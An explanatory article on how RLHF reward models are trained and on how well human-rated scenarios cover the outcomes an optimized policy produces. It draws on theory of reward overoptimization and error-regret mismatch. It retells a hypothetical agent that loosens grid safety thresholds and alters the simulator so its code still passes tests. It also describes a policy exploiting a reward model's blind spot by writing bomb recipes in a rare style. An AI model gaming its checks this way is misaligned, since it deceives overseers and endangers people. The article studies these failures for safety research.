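# Measuring how well human-rated scenarios cover the futures that matter

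## How rated scenarios become a reward model

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how much people would prefer an outcome. Developers train one when they want an AI system to do something that people can recognize as good but can't easily write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or making a simulated robot do a backflip. People compare examples of the behavior, a neural network learns a score that fits their choices, and a training procedure then adjusts the AI system so that its outputs score higher. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction. Lambert notes that developers of language models now also train on rewards that a program can verify. But no such program exists for most of what people want from a system.

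People can rate only so many scenarios. A system that has learned to score highly may produce outcomes unlike any of them, and the reward model then has to extrapolate to score those outcomes. How far and how badly it extrapolates depends on choices at every stage of the pipeline, starting with the comparisons.

### Collecting comparisons

Each item of training data for a reward model consists of a pair of outcomes and an annotator's choice between them. The outcomes may be written descriptions of a situation, recordings from a simulator, or texts generated by a language model. The annotator may be a person or another AI system. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, a language model is asked to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One reply names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts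 with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. Each judgment typically took three to five seconds, and an experiment needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves, in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do consecutive backflips. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare two clips consistently than to score one.

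This feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. This makes the method practical, and it also makes the choice of clips very important.

The choice of response pairs limits what a reward model can learn, even before anyone optimizes against it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad. A model trained on such data may learn about format, or when to refuse a request, but nothing about subtle untruths.

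### Turning comparisons into scores

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each outcome $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

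Suppose a reward model scores the Rayleigh-scattering reply at 2.0 and the vague one at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the better reply is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Only differences count, as Lambert points out, so a score of 3 doesn't by itself mean that a reply is good. The zero point is arbitrary, and a developer has to set it by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for instance, shifts the scores so that human-written reference summaries average zero. Christiano and colleagues compare reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

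Fitting the model means adjusting the network so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picked the Rayleigh reply, the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, about 0.20. If the person picked the vague one, which the model gave an 18% chance, the loss is about 1.70, and the update is much larger and moves the two scores towards each other. Training minimizes the average loss over the whole dataset. The network is typically a language model with one added layer that outputs a single number, and developers usually make only one pass over the data, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

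Bradley–Terry is a convenient approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* states explicitly that using it doesn't imply that human values really lie on one numerical scale. The basic formula also doesn't account for carelessness. As the gap between two scores grows, the predicted chance of a "wrong" choice falls towards zero, but real raters slip at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random.

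### Optimizing a policy against the scores

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions. "Turn the heating on below 19 degrees" is a policy for a thermostat. A language model is a policy that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a request. Once developers have a reward model, they have two common ways to get higher-scoring outputs from a policy.

Best-of-n does not change the policy. The policy generates $n$ outputs, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. If four replies score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, as in one row of Lambert's example table, the user sees the reply that scored 0.7.

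In reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats thousands of times, with each round starting from the policy the previous round produced.

To say how far either method has moved a policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average, over the outputs of the new policy $P$, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output is under $P$ than under the old policy $Q$:

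$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Say a chatbot used to open half its replies with a greeting and, after training, opens 90% of them that way. The KL divergence for that feature alone is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). If nothing had changed, it would be zero. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence isn't a true distance, although people in the field often call it one. The divergence grows large when the new policy often produces things that the old one almost never did.

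The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy has an exact formula, provided no two outputs tie. If all possible outputs are ranked by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), an output at rank $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of a single draw. This factor is a density ratio, and averaging its logarithm over the outputs that best-of-n keeps gives $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula in its experiments, where $n = 1{,}000$ corresponds to about 6 nats and $n = 60{,}000$ to about 10, so taking sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning can move much further from it because each update builds on the last.

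Developers normally put a brake on that travel. They subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the reply, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of an earlier policy, and $\beta$ a number that sets how strong the brake is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason in a sentence: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The worry is an old one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the range where the reward model is valid, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* says much the same a year later.

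The penalty measures distance from an earlier policy, but the designers care about distance from the scenarios that people rated. These two distances roughly agree if the rated responses came from that earlier policy, and otherwise they may not.

### Why optimization itself causes distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. For example, a model that learned to predict journey times from summer traffic will encounter distribution shift in January because the weather has changed. With a reward model, the optimizer causes the shift, and does so in a particular direction.

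Any learned score has errors. Scoring some outcomes too low does limited damage, since the policy only learns to avoid a few things it could have done. Scoring outcomes too high is more harmful. The optimizer has access only to the score, not to an outcome's true value, so it makes high-scoring outcomes more common whether they are good or were overrated by mistake. Overestimates that were rare in the rated data can therefore become common in the policy's output.

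The penalized objective shows how strong the effect is. Lambert derives the policy that maximizes it exactly:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply starts with its old probability and gets a multiplier that is exponential in its score. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and two replies that are equally good and were equally likely before training. If the reward model overrates one of them by half a point, that reply ends up $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other. A weaker brake makes the ratio larger.

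Christiano and colleagues ran into this in the game of Pong when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program stood in for the human judge and always chose the clip that had earned more reward in the game. The player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. According to the researchers, the situations the player reached kept changing as it learned, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the player maximized that part.

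This is a small result from a toy setting, but the synthetic judge's labels followed the game's own reward, so human error can't explain the failure. The problem was the choice of clips to label. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* includes a version of that remedy, in which raters judge fresh samples and the developers periodically retrain the reward model. This helps while the ratings continue, but at some point they stop, and the developers have to decide whether the reward model is good enough.

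### Two regions

In an invented example, engineers want an AI system to draw up daily operating plans for a power grid. They build a rated set of 10,000 scenarios, and in each one an experienced operator compares a proposed plan with a standard plan and picks the better one. In 9,990 familiar scenarios, labeled region A, the proposed plan keeps a comfortable reserve of generating capacity. In the other ten, labeled region B, it keeps almost no reserve. The operators rejected all ten of those plans because a single broken generator would black out a city.

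In region A, the operators always picked the cheaper of the two plans. The reward model learns this rule and applies it everywhere. It is right every time in region A, but in region B, where plans are cheapest, it wrongly scores the dangerous plan above the standard one every time. Its accuracy on the rated set is 9,990 out of 10,000, or 99.9%.

The ten mistakes add very little to the training loss. If the model gives the operator's choice an 18% chance in each of the ten, as with the surprising choice in the sky example, each mistake adds 1.70 to the total loss. Together, they raise the average loss over 10,000 comparisons by 0.0017.

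The engineers now optimize using best-of-n. Suppose the starting policy proposes a region B plan once in every thousand tries, the same rate as in the rated set, and every B plan outscores every A plan because it is cheaper. Best-of-n then picks a B plan whenever there is at least one among the $n$ candidates, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. That probability is 1.6% with 16 candidates, 9.5% with 100, and 50% with 693.

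Reinforcement learning can produce the same result even with a KL penalty. For B plans to go from one in a thousand to one in two, the exponential multiplier has to favor them by a factor of 999. If $\beta = 0.1$ and, for simplicity, scores are uniform within each region, a B plan needs to score only 0.69 points above an A plan. Under Bradley–Terry, that gap corresponds to a two-to-one preference, so a modest error in the reward model is enough to cause the shift.

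Half the policy's outcomes now lie in region B. The reward model is right about the half in A and wrong about the half in B, so its accuracy is 50% on the plans the system produces, though still 99.9% on the rated set. If the engineers had set aside a random tenth of the ratings as a test, those 1,000 scenarios would contain one from region B on average, and accuracy on the test would also be about 99.9%. Meanwhile, the average score of the policy's plans has gone up, as the engineers had hoped. Neither the test nor the average score would have revealed the problem before deployment.

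## What coverage means and which futures count

The grid engineers' reward model was right about 99.9% of the rated set and about 50% of the plans that the optimized system produced. The ratings and parameters were the same in both measurements, so the difference came from the plans. We therefore can't say how well 10,000 scenarios cover what matters until someone names the outcomes they are supposed to cover.

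### A relation between ratings, models and a target

Coverage is how far a rated set limits a reward model's errors on a stated target distribution, which is the distribution of outcomes the model needs to be right about. It depends on all the reward models that the developers could have ended up with and that fit the ratings closely. The candidates might be every setting of a network's parameters, or every formula of some simple type. If all the models that fit also score the target outcomes about right, the rated set covers the target. If some of them are badly wrong there, the developers are relying on luck, or on the biases of their training procedure, to have picked a good one.

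In symbols, let $r^*$ be the true reward and let $D$ be a distribution over pairs of outcomes. A reward model's error on $D$ is

$$\mathrm{err}_D(r) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\sim D}\Big[\big((r_i - r_j) - (r^*_i - r^*_j)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

The formula uses differences because comparisons reveal nothing else. For a class of reward models $\mathcal{G}$, a rated distribution $\mu$, a target $T$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, coverage is good when this number is small:

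$$\max\{\,\mathrm{err}_T(r) : r \in \mathcal{G},\ \mathrm{err}_\mu(r) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Suppose the grid model's "cheaper is better" rule is exactly right in region A but misjudges the gap between plans by 3 points in region B. Only one in a thousand rated scenarios is in B, so the rule's error on the rated set is about 0.09, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. Half of the optimized system's plans are in B, so the rule's error on those plans is about 2.1.

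*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm keeps every reward model that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, then looks for the policy that does best, relative to a reference, under the least favorable of those models. The paper proves that the resulting policy can compete with any policy the comparisons cover, even if they leave much else uncovered. It also expresses coverage as a single ratio, a coverage coefficient, which *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates for prompts and responses.

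*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes between covering what one policy visits and covering what every policy visits. The choice of target can matter a lot. A grid policy that proposes only region A plans lands in A 1.001 times as often as the rated set does, while one that proposes only region B plans lands in B 1,000 times as often. Requiring coverage of every policy means planning for the factor of 1,000, even if the system will never reach B.

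### Three targets

Ordinary use is the mix of outcomes a system produces while it behaves much as it did before optimization. For the grid, one plan in a thousand is a region B plan. Developers can measure errors on this mix with a random sample of ratings kept out of training, provided they drew their scenarios from real use.

The outcomes an optimizer visits are harder to pin down because they change with the optimizer and the reward model. Best-of-n chose region B plans more often when it had more candidates, so a claim about coverage has to state which optimizer was used and how much optimization it applied. If the engineers add ratings that correct the reward model's mistake in region B, the optimizer stops proposing those plans and shifts to whatever the corrected model overrates most. Those plans may be in a region nobody has rated, and checking coverage of the old outcomes again wouldn't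 find them.

Gaps at the top of the reward scale are a particular problem because optimization pushes a policy toward high scores. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They point out that if the comparisons include no responses with high true reward, the data may not determine the reward in that range. They also prove that a training step leaves a response's probability unchanged if that response can't occur in the data. In practice, networks share parameters between responses, so the probability would probably still change, but no comparison would train it directly.

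The remaining target weights each outcome in proportion to $p(x)\,h(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the outcome's probability and $h(x)$ is the harm from misjudging it. Suppose a mistake in region A wastes one unit of money and a mistake in region B causes a citywide blackout that costs 10,000 units. Region B then has about 91% of the weight even in ordinary use, and the reward model's accuracy on this target is only about 9%.

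For a system about to be deployed, it makes sense to combine the last two targets, taking $p$ from what the optimized policy does and $h$ from the consequences. Developers can estimate $p$ by running the policy, but they need a severity scale to estimate $h$.

### What coverage is not

The number of ratings also matters, separately from coverage. More comparisons of the same kind shrink the tolerance $\varepsilon$ because fewer reward models still fit. In the guarantee that Zhan and colleagues prove, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the coverage coefficient, so doubling the coefficient quadruples the comparisons needed. If the ratings leave the error on a target unbounded, adding more ratings of the same kind will not bound it.

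Topic counts can also mislead. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, had a language model sort the prompts in open preference datasets into twelve task categories. Requests for information made up 51% of the HelpSteer dataset and 49% of UltraFeedback, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up 2–6% each. These figures don't show whether a dataset covers dangerous outcomes, since the planning category could contain ten thousand plans and none that runs short of reserve. They are a weak guide even to benchmark scores. Math makes up 29% of the ORPO dataset and 17% of TuluDPO, yet the two main models in the study did better on the MATH benchmark after training on TuluDPO, though ORPO came out ahead on GSM8K, another math benchmark. The researchers also assembled a mixture 30% smaller than TuluDPO that beat it on key benchmarks. However,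 AI judges rather than people supplied the labels and quality scores behind that mixture, and benchmark scores don't measure coverage of dangerous outcomes.

Varying the wording adds even less. Rephrasing each of the 10,000 grid scenarios ten ways gives 100,000 comparisons and may usefully train the reward model to ignore phrasing, but each new pair of plans differs in cost and reserve exactly as the original pair did.

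Researchers in reinforcement learning also use "coverage" for a property of the policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define a policy's response coverage as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best responses to the request $x$. This is the average number of samples it takes to see a best response, so a low value is good. They show that it can get much worse while the average reward rises, and they call this coverage collapse.

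An invented example shows how that can happen. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 10%, a nearly-as-good one has a reward of 0.9 and starts at 70%, and a useless one has the remaining 20%. A small step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, raises the average reward mostly by moving probability from the useless response to the nearly-as-good one, and the best response also loses a little probability. In the problem Huang and colleagues construct, response coverage starts at six or lower and worsens exponentially as the required accuracy gets stricter, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty.

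The reward in that problem is correct throughout, but the policy stops finding the best response. When a rated set has poor coverage, the reward is wrong, and good response coverage can then make matters worse. If the grid engineers counted the plans that the flawed reward model scores highest as "best", their starting policy would have a response coverage of 1,000, because it proposes a region B plan once in a thousand tries, and improving that number would bring the blackout sooner.

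### A huge set with a hole, and a small set without one

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. These changes increase its reward but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

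Now imagine ten million human comparisons of grid plans, covering every season, thousands of towns and forty languages. Every plan leaves the thresholds alone, because it didn't occur to anyone to touch them. Suppose a reward model in this case is a weighted sum

$$r = w_c\,c + w_s\,s + w_t\,t,$$

where $c$ is the money saved, $s$ is the spare capacity, and $t$ is 1 if the thresholds are intact and 0 if they aren't. The difference in $t$ is zero in every pair, so the weight $w_t$ drops out of every prediction. A model with $w_t = 0$ and a model with $w_t = 100$ fit the ratings equally well, and ten million more comparisons of this kind won't separate them. A trained network will still give some score to a plan with loosened thresholds, but that score comes from the defaults of the training procedure or from whatever the network learned before it saw any ratings.

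The comparisons can determine the weight on $t$ only if some pairs put a plan with intact thresholds next to one with loosened thresholds. If half the pairs showed two intact plans and the other half showed two loosened ones, $t$ would vary across the dataset, but the difference within each pair would still be zero. The linear version of the coverage coefficient reflects this because it uses the covariance of feature differences within pairs. The ten million comparisons give excellent coverage for a policy that never touches the thresholds, but they leave the most important weight undetermined for an optimizer that learns to change them.

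At the other extreme, suppose we have 200 comparisons between outages of under three hours in one small town. People care only about $h$, the total number of customer-hours without power, and the class contains only models of the form $r = -w\,h$ with $w$ positive. We use the comparisons to estimate $w$. Month-long outages across a continent have zero probability under the rated distribution, so their density ratio is infinite. The model still ranks them correctly, even if its estimate of $w$ is 10% off.

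Zhan and colleagues find the same dependence on the class of models. Their coefficient can be as large as the square root of the maximum density ratio when the class contains every possible function, but it can be much smaller when the class is narrow.

But the small set succeeds only because the true reward belongs to the class, an assumption of the theorem known as realizability. If people also care whether a hospital is among the customers who lose power, and no rated pair differed on this, the small set has the same kind of gap as the huge one. The fit to the ratings could still look perfect. Using a narrow class means relying on an assumption in place of ratings, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

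Most real cases probably fall between these two. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes one simplified version in its extension of a theorem on how many bits of information a safe objective needs. The paper divides outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards in different cells are unrelated. An accurate score for one outcome therefore gives the reward for every outcome in its cell, but no information about rewards in other cells.

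### A scale for severity

The harm of 10,000 units in the grid example was arbitrary. Setting such weights for real use requires a scale with meaningful fixed points. Theorists commonly use regret, which is the best achievable value minus the value actually achieved. Some divide regret by the difference between the best and worst achievable values to get a number from 0 to 1.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reject both ends of that scale. A system that falls short of the best case may still do a lot of good, so regret alone can't separate a disappointing success from a disaster. The worst case is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry about misaligned AI is that a system pursues some other goal and wrecks things people value as a side effect. They compare this to people clearing a rainforest, which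 is catastrophic for the animals but not as bad as deliberate torture would be.

They propose two other fixed points. Baseline value, $V^\emptyset$, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent and the world carries on from its present state, including whatever people go on to do. Anything below it is a net harm. But a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it, so the definition needs a lower point as well. Orthogonal value, $V^\perp$, is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A system's expected value $V$ is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

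$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

At η = 1, the system has done as much damage as replacing the world's future with one unrelated to what people want.

Suppose that in some invented world the best achievable value is 100, the baseline is 60, the orthogonal value is 0 and the worst case is −900. The two scales treat the same systems very differently:

| Expected value of the system | Scaled regret | Largest η that applies |
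|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.03 | none, better than no deployment |
| 55 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

The extreme worst case squeezes everything else into the bottom tenth of the regret scale.

The formal definition of orthogonal value considers distributions over trajectories (sequences of world states) that are statistically independent of the true reward, and uses the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Unlike an orthogonal trajectory, the real future isn't independent of human preferences, which benefits people. They have already shaped the world to suit themselves and will keep doing so, and evolution has fitted their wants to their environment. Humans want oxygen, for example, because they evolved on a planet that has it.

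Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with one spot people want to be near and one they want to avoid. The orthogonal value is exactly zero, and the baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people go on to make.

For a more realistic example, they use the computer game Minecraft, where a player may spend a long time building a city out of blocks. A program of only 12 symbols, not counting the standard opening and closing code, can fill the world with random blocks. They argue informally that no program this short could describe a city the player would like, or one the player would hate, such as a city of spider-shaped buildings for someone with a phobia of spiders. With orthogonal value, the player would therefore lose the city but would not end up with the spider-shaped buildings.

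Engineers could grade a gap in coverage by taking a reward model that fits the ratings but is wrong in the gap, estimating the expected value of a policy optimized against it, and finding the largest η that applies. A gap that leads the grid operator to pay for needless reserve would score near zero, while one that results in the permanent destruction of the grid and much that depends on it would score far higher.

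This stretches the definition, which applies to the design of a whole agent and averages over everything that might happen, so it can hide rare disasters. In the invented world from the table, a system that achieves 61 in 999 of 1,000 deployments and 0 in the other has an expected value of about 60.9. That is above the baseline, so the system doesn't count as harmful. It would be safer to grade each gap by the expected value once the system has entered it, and to separately report the probability of entering it.

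### What is hard to estimate

Baseline value depends on a future that won't happen if the agent goes into service. Engineers can use existing records to make a fair guess about a grid over the next month, but over decades they would have to predict what people would have built without the agent. They also need a discount factor, which sets how much later events count. The toy world uses 0.9 per step, which would be a strange choice for judging irreversible harm because a loss fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its size.

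Orthogonal value raises a more technical problem because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, and which program is shortest depends on the programming language. The authors concede that someone could design a language in which the ideal Minecraft city is the simplest thing to describe. They regard such languages as pathological, but leave open why simple descriptions in ordinary languages should lead to bad worlds. Orthogonal value still improves on the lower reference point in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which was what a highly capable agent would achieve while optimizing a reward unrelated to human preferences. The authors dropped that version because it relied on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

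Both values are also averages over the designer's uncertainty about how the world works, what state it is in and what people want. Designers who start from different beliefs may therefore grade the same system differently.

The true reward appears in every term and is the hardest quantity to obtain. If engineers use the reward model to grade its own gaps, its errors will carry over into the grades. This may not matter much for the most severe outcomes, because almost anyone would recognize the loss of everything people have built as a catastrophe. But for less extreme outcomes, such as when a gap might leave a city without power for either a day or a year, someone has to judge the severity without the reward model's help.

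## Why low error on rated scenarios can still allow serious harm

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning how often it ranks pairs of outputs the way raters did on comparisons that weren't used in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy for a given prompt as the probability that the reward model and the true reward put two outputs in the same order. This definition works for any distribution of output pairs, so developers have to choose one, and they usually choose the one the training data came from.

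### What held-out accuracy does guarantee

If the held-out comparisons are a random sample from the same source as the training data, a reward model's accuracy on them is a sound estimate of its accuracy on that source, without any assumption about how neural networks behave. A model that gets all of 1,000 held-out comparisons right has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.3% on comparisons from that source.

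In the grid example, region B made up 0.1% of the rated scenarios, so a model with an error rate of 0.3% could be wrong about every plan in region B. A random sample of 1,000 scenarios has a 37% chance of containing none from region B, and a perfect score on such a sample is no evidence that the model is accurate in region B.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. Each model in turn served as the gold reward (the score treated as the truth), with the other nine as imperfect proxy rewards (the scores that a policy optimizes). This gave 90 pairs, with no human judge involved. For each pair, they optimized a policy on the proxy and measured its improvement on the gold reward as a share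 of the improvement available from optimizing the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

The setup probably favors accuracy. Random flips spread mistakes over all the training data, so unlike the grid model, none of the ten models had its errors concentrated in one region.

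Wen and colleagues also varied the test pairs. Taking the responses from the same language model they later optimized didn't reliably help. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, and for PPO, a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO optimizing more aggressively, which makes errors near the top of the scale more important.

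How well public benchmark scores predict training results also depends on the optimizer and the prompts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict performance in best-of-n, but that results in RLHF also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares accuracy on that benchmark with accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. Benchmark accuracy predicted training outcomes much less well, and reward models that scored higher on the benchmark tended to produce worse policies. Here too, another reward model served as the ground truth.

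These experiments measured average quality, which a rare disaster would barely change. We need theory to find out whether low error rules out disasters.

### When a rated distribution is safe

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies "error-regret mismatch", in which a reward model has low error on its training distribution but the policy optimized against it has high regret. Regret here runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

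Their setting is a system that observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, over and over, earning a true reward $R(s,a)$ each time. The rated distribution $D$ gives a probability to every state-action pair. As Lukas Fluri explains in a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the definition of safety involves an allowed error ε and an allowed regret $L$. A learned reward $\hat R$ passes the error test if

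$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\operatorname{range} R}\right]\le \varepsilon,$$

where range $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward. The distribution $D$ is safe if, for every $\hat R$ that passes, any policy that is optimal for $\hat R$ has true regret below $L$. If even one reward model passes the test and leads to a worse policy, $D$ is unsafe, however unlikely training would be to produce that model. In the terms of the previous section, this is coverage with no restriction on the class of reward models.

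If $D$ gives every state-action pair positive probability, then for any allowed regret above zero, a small enough allowed error makes $D$ safe. As the average error shrinks towards zero, the error on each pair must shrink too, until a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is also within the allowed regret for the true one.

How small the error has to be is another matter. The paper proves that $D$ is safe if

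$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J_R}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot \min_{(s,a)} D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and range $J_R$ is the gap in total discounted reward between the best and worst policies. That gap is never more than range $R$ divided by $1-\gamma$, so the fractions before the minimum multiply to at most $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and we allow a regret of 0.1, then even in the best case the error must be below $0.71 \times 10^{-6} \times 0.1$, or about 7 in 100 million.

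The limit is this strict because all of a reward model's allowed error can fall on the rarest pair. With a limit of 7 in 100 million, the model's score for that pair can be off by 7% of the reward range, but with a limit of one in a thousand, which most developers would be pleased with, it can be off by 1,000 times the range. Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a better proof wouldn't relax the limit much.

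The probability can also be far lower than one in a million. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can give about $10^{47}$ different ten-token replies, so the rarest of them has a probability of at most about $10^{-47}$ in any rated set. Nobody could confirm an error that small by sampling.

### Rare regions and numerous bad policies

Developers normally choose an error ε they can achieve and then collect ratings. For that ε, the distribution $D$ is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and everything it does has a combined probability below ε under $D$.

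The proof alters the true reward only on the state-action pairs that the bad policy visits, giving each of them the highest true reward. This changes the reward by at most its full range, and only on pairs with a combined probability below ε, so the altered reward passes the error test. Under the altered reward, the bad policy earns the maximum at every step and is therefore optimal.

For the grid, if we treat each plan as a single action, the bad policy proposes only region B plans. Any allowed error above 0.1% of the reward range therefore leaves the distribution unsafe.

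The engineers could collect far more ratings of region B, but a chatbot example in Lukas Fluri's summary shows the limits of that remedy. Developers train a reward model to penalize helpful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. But a bomb recipe can be written in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be very rare in the ratings. The reward model can overrate a rare style while barely increasing its training error, and a policy can then learn to use that style.

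A corollary shows that every possible rated distribution is unsafe if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ policies that each have regret of at least $L$, and no two of them ever visit the same state-action pair. With an allowed error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Their shares of the rated distribution can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them has a share of 1% or less, which is within the allowed error.

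This doesn't contradict the encouraging result, because there we choose the distribution first. As long as that distribution leaves nothing out, we can always find an error small enough to make it safe. But if we choose the error first, there may be no distribution that works.

Fluri and colleagues also show that, for optimization without a penalty, a distribution $D$ is safe exactly when the probabilities it assigns satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Writing these inequalities down requires knowing the true reward and how the environment responds to every action, so a developer who could check them would not need a reward model.

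### What a KL penalty changes

The results so far assume a policy that fully maximizes the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues also prove similar results for a policy penalized for moving away from a reference policy. If $D$ covers everything and the error is small enough, the penalized policy does better than the reference policy, unless the reference was already the best choice under the penalized objective. But $D$ is unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to everything that some worst-case policy does. How low the probability must be depends on the environment and the strength of the penalty.

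Another theorem covers RLHF as developers practice it on language models, with Bradley–Terry comparisons between responses that the reference policy generated. This should be the most favorable case for the penalty, because it then measures distance from the rated responses too. However the prompts are chosen, the rated set is still unsafe if every prompt has at least one response that is bad enough and that the reference policy is unlikely enough to give. The researchers expect this to hold for real language models, which spread a tiny amount of probability over an enormous number of responses.

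The penalty is weak in the grid example because it grows only with the logarithm of a plan's rarity, while the plan's contribution to training error falls in direct proportion to its probability. With β = 0.1, region B plans needed an advantage of 0.69 points to go from a probability of one in a thousand to one in two. A plan that starts at one in a million needs 1.38 points to reach one in two. It therefore has to be overrated by only twice as much, even though the ratings that could expose the mistake are a thousand times scarcer.

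### The worst-case objection

These theorems all concern the worst reward model that fits the ratings, but training doesn't specifically select for the worst one. A network that has learned to penalize bomb recipes in English will probably also penalize them with cat emojis between the words. Lukas Fluri concedes in the summary that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis predicts, that the same should be true of reward learning, and that it's still unclear how many of the failures seen in practice come from the mechanism in the paper. Fluri presents the results as only weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

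The RLHF theorem doesn't resolve this objection, although the summary presents it as a sign that the details of a particular method won't prevent the problem. The theorem accounts for the form of the comparisons and the KL penalty, but it still allows any reward model that passes the error test. A theorem limited to the models that training is likely to produce would need a theory of how networks generalize.

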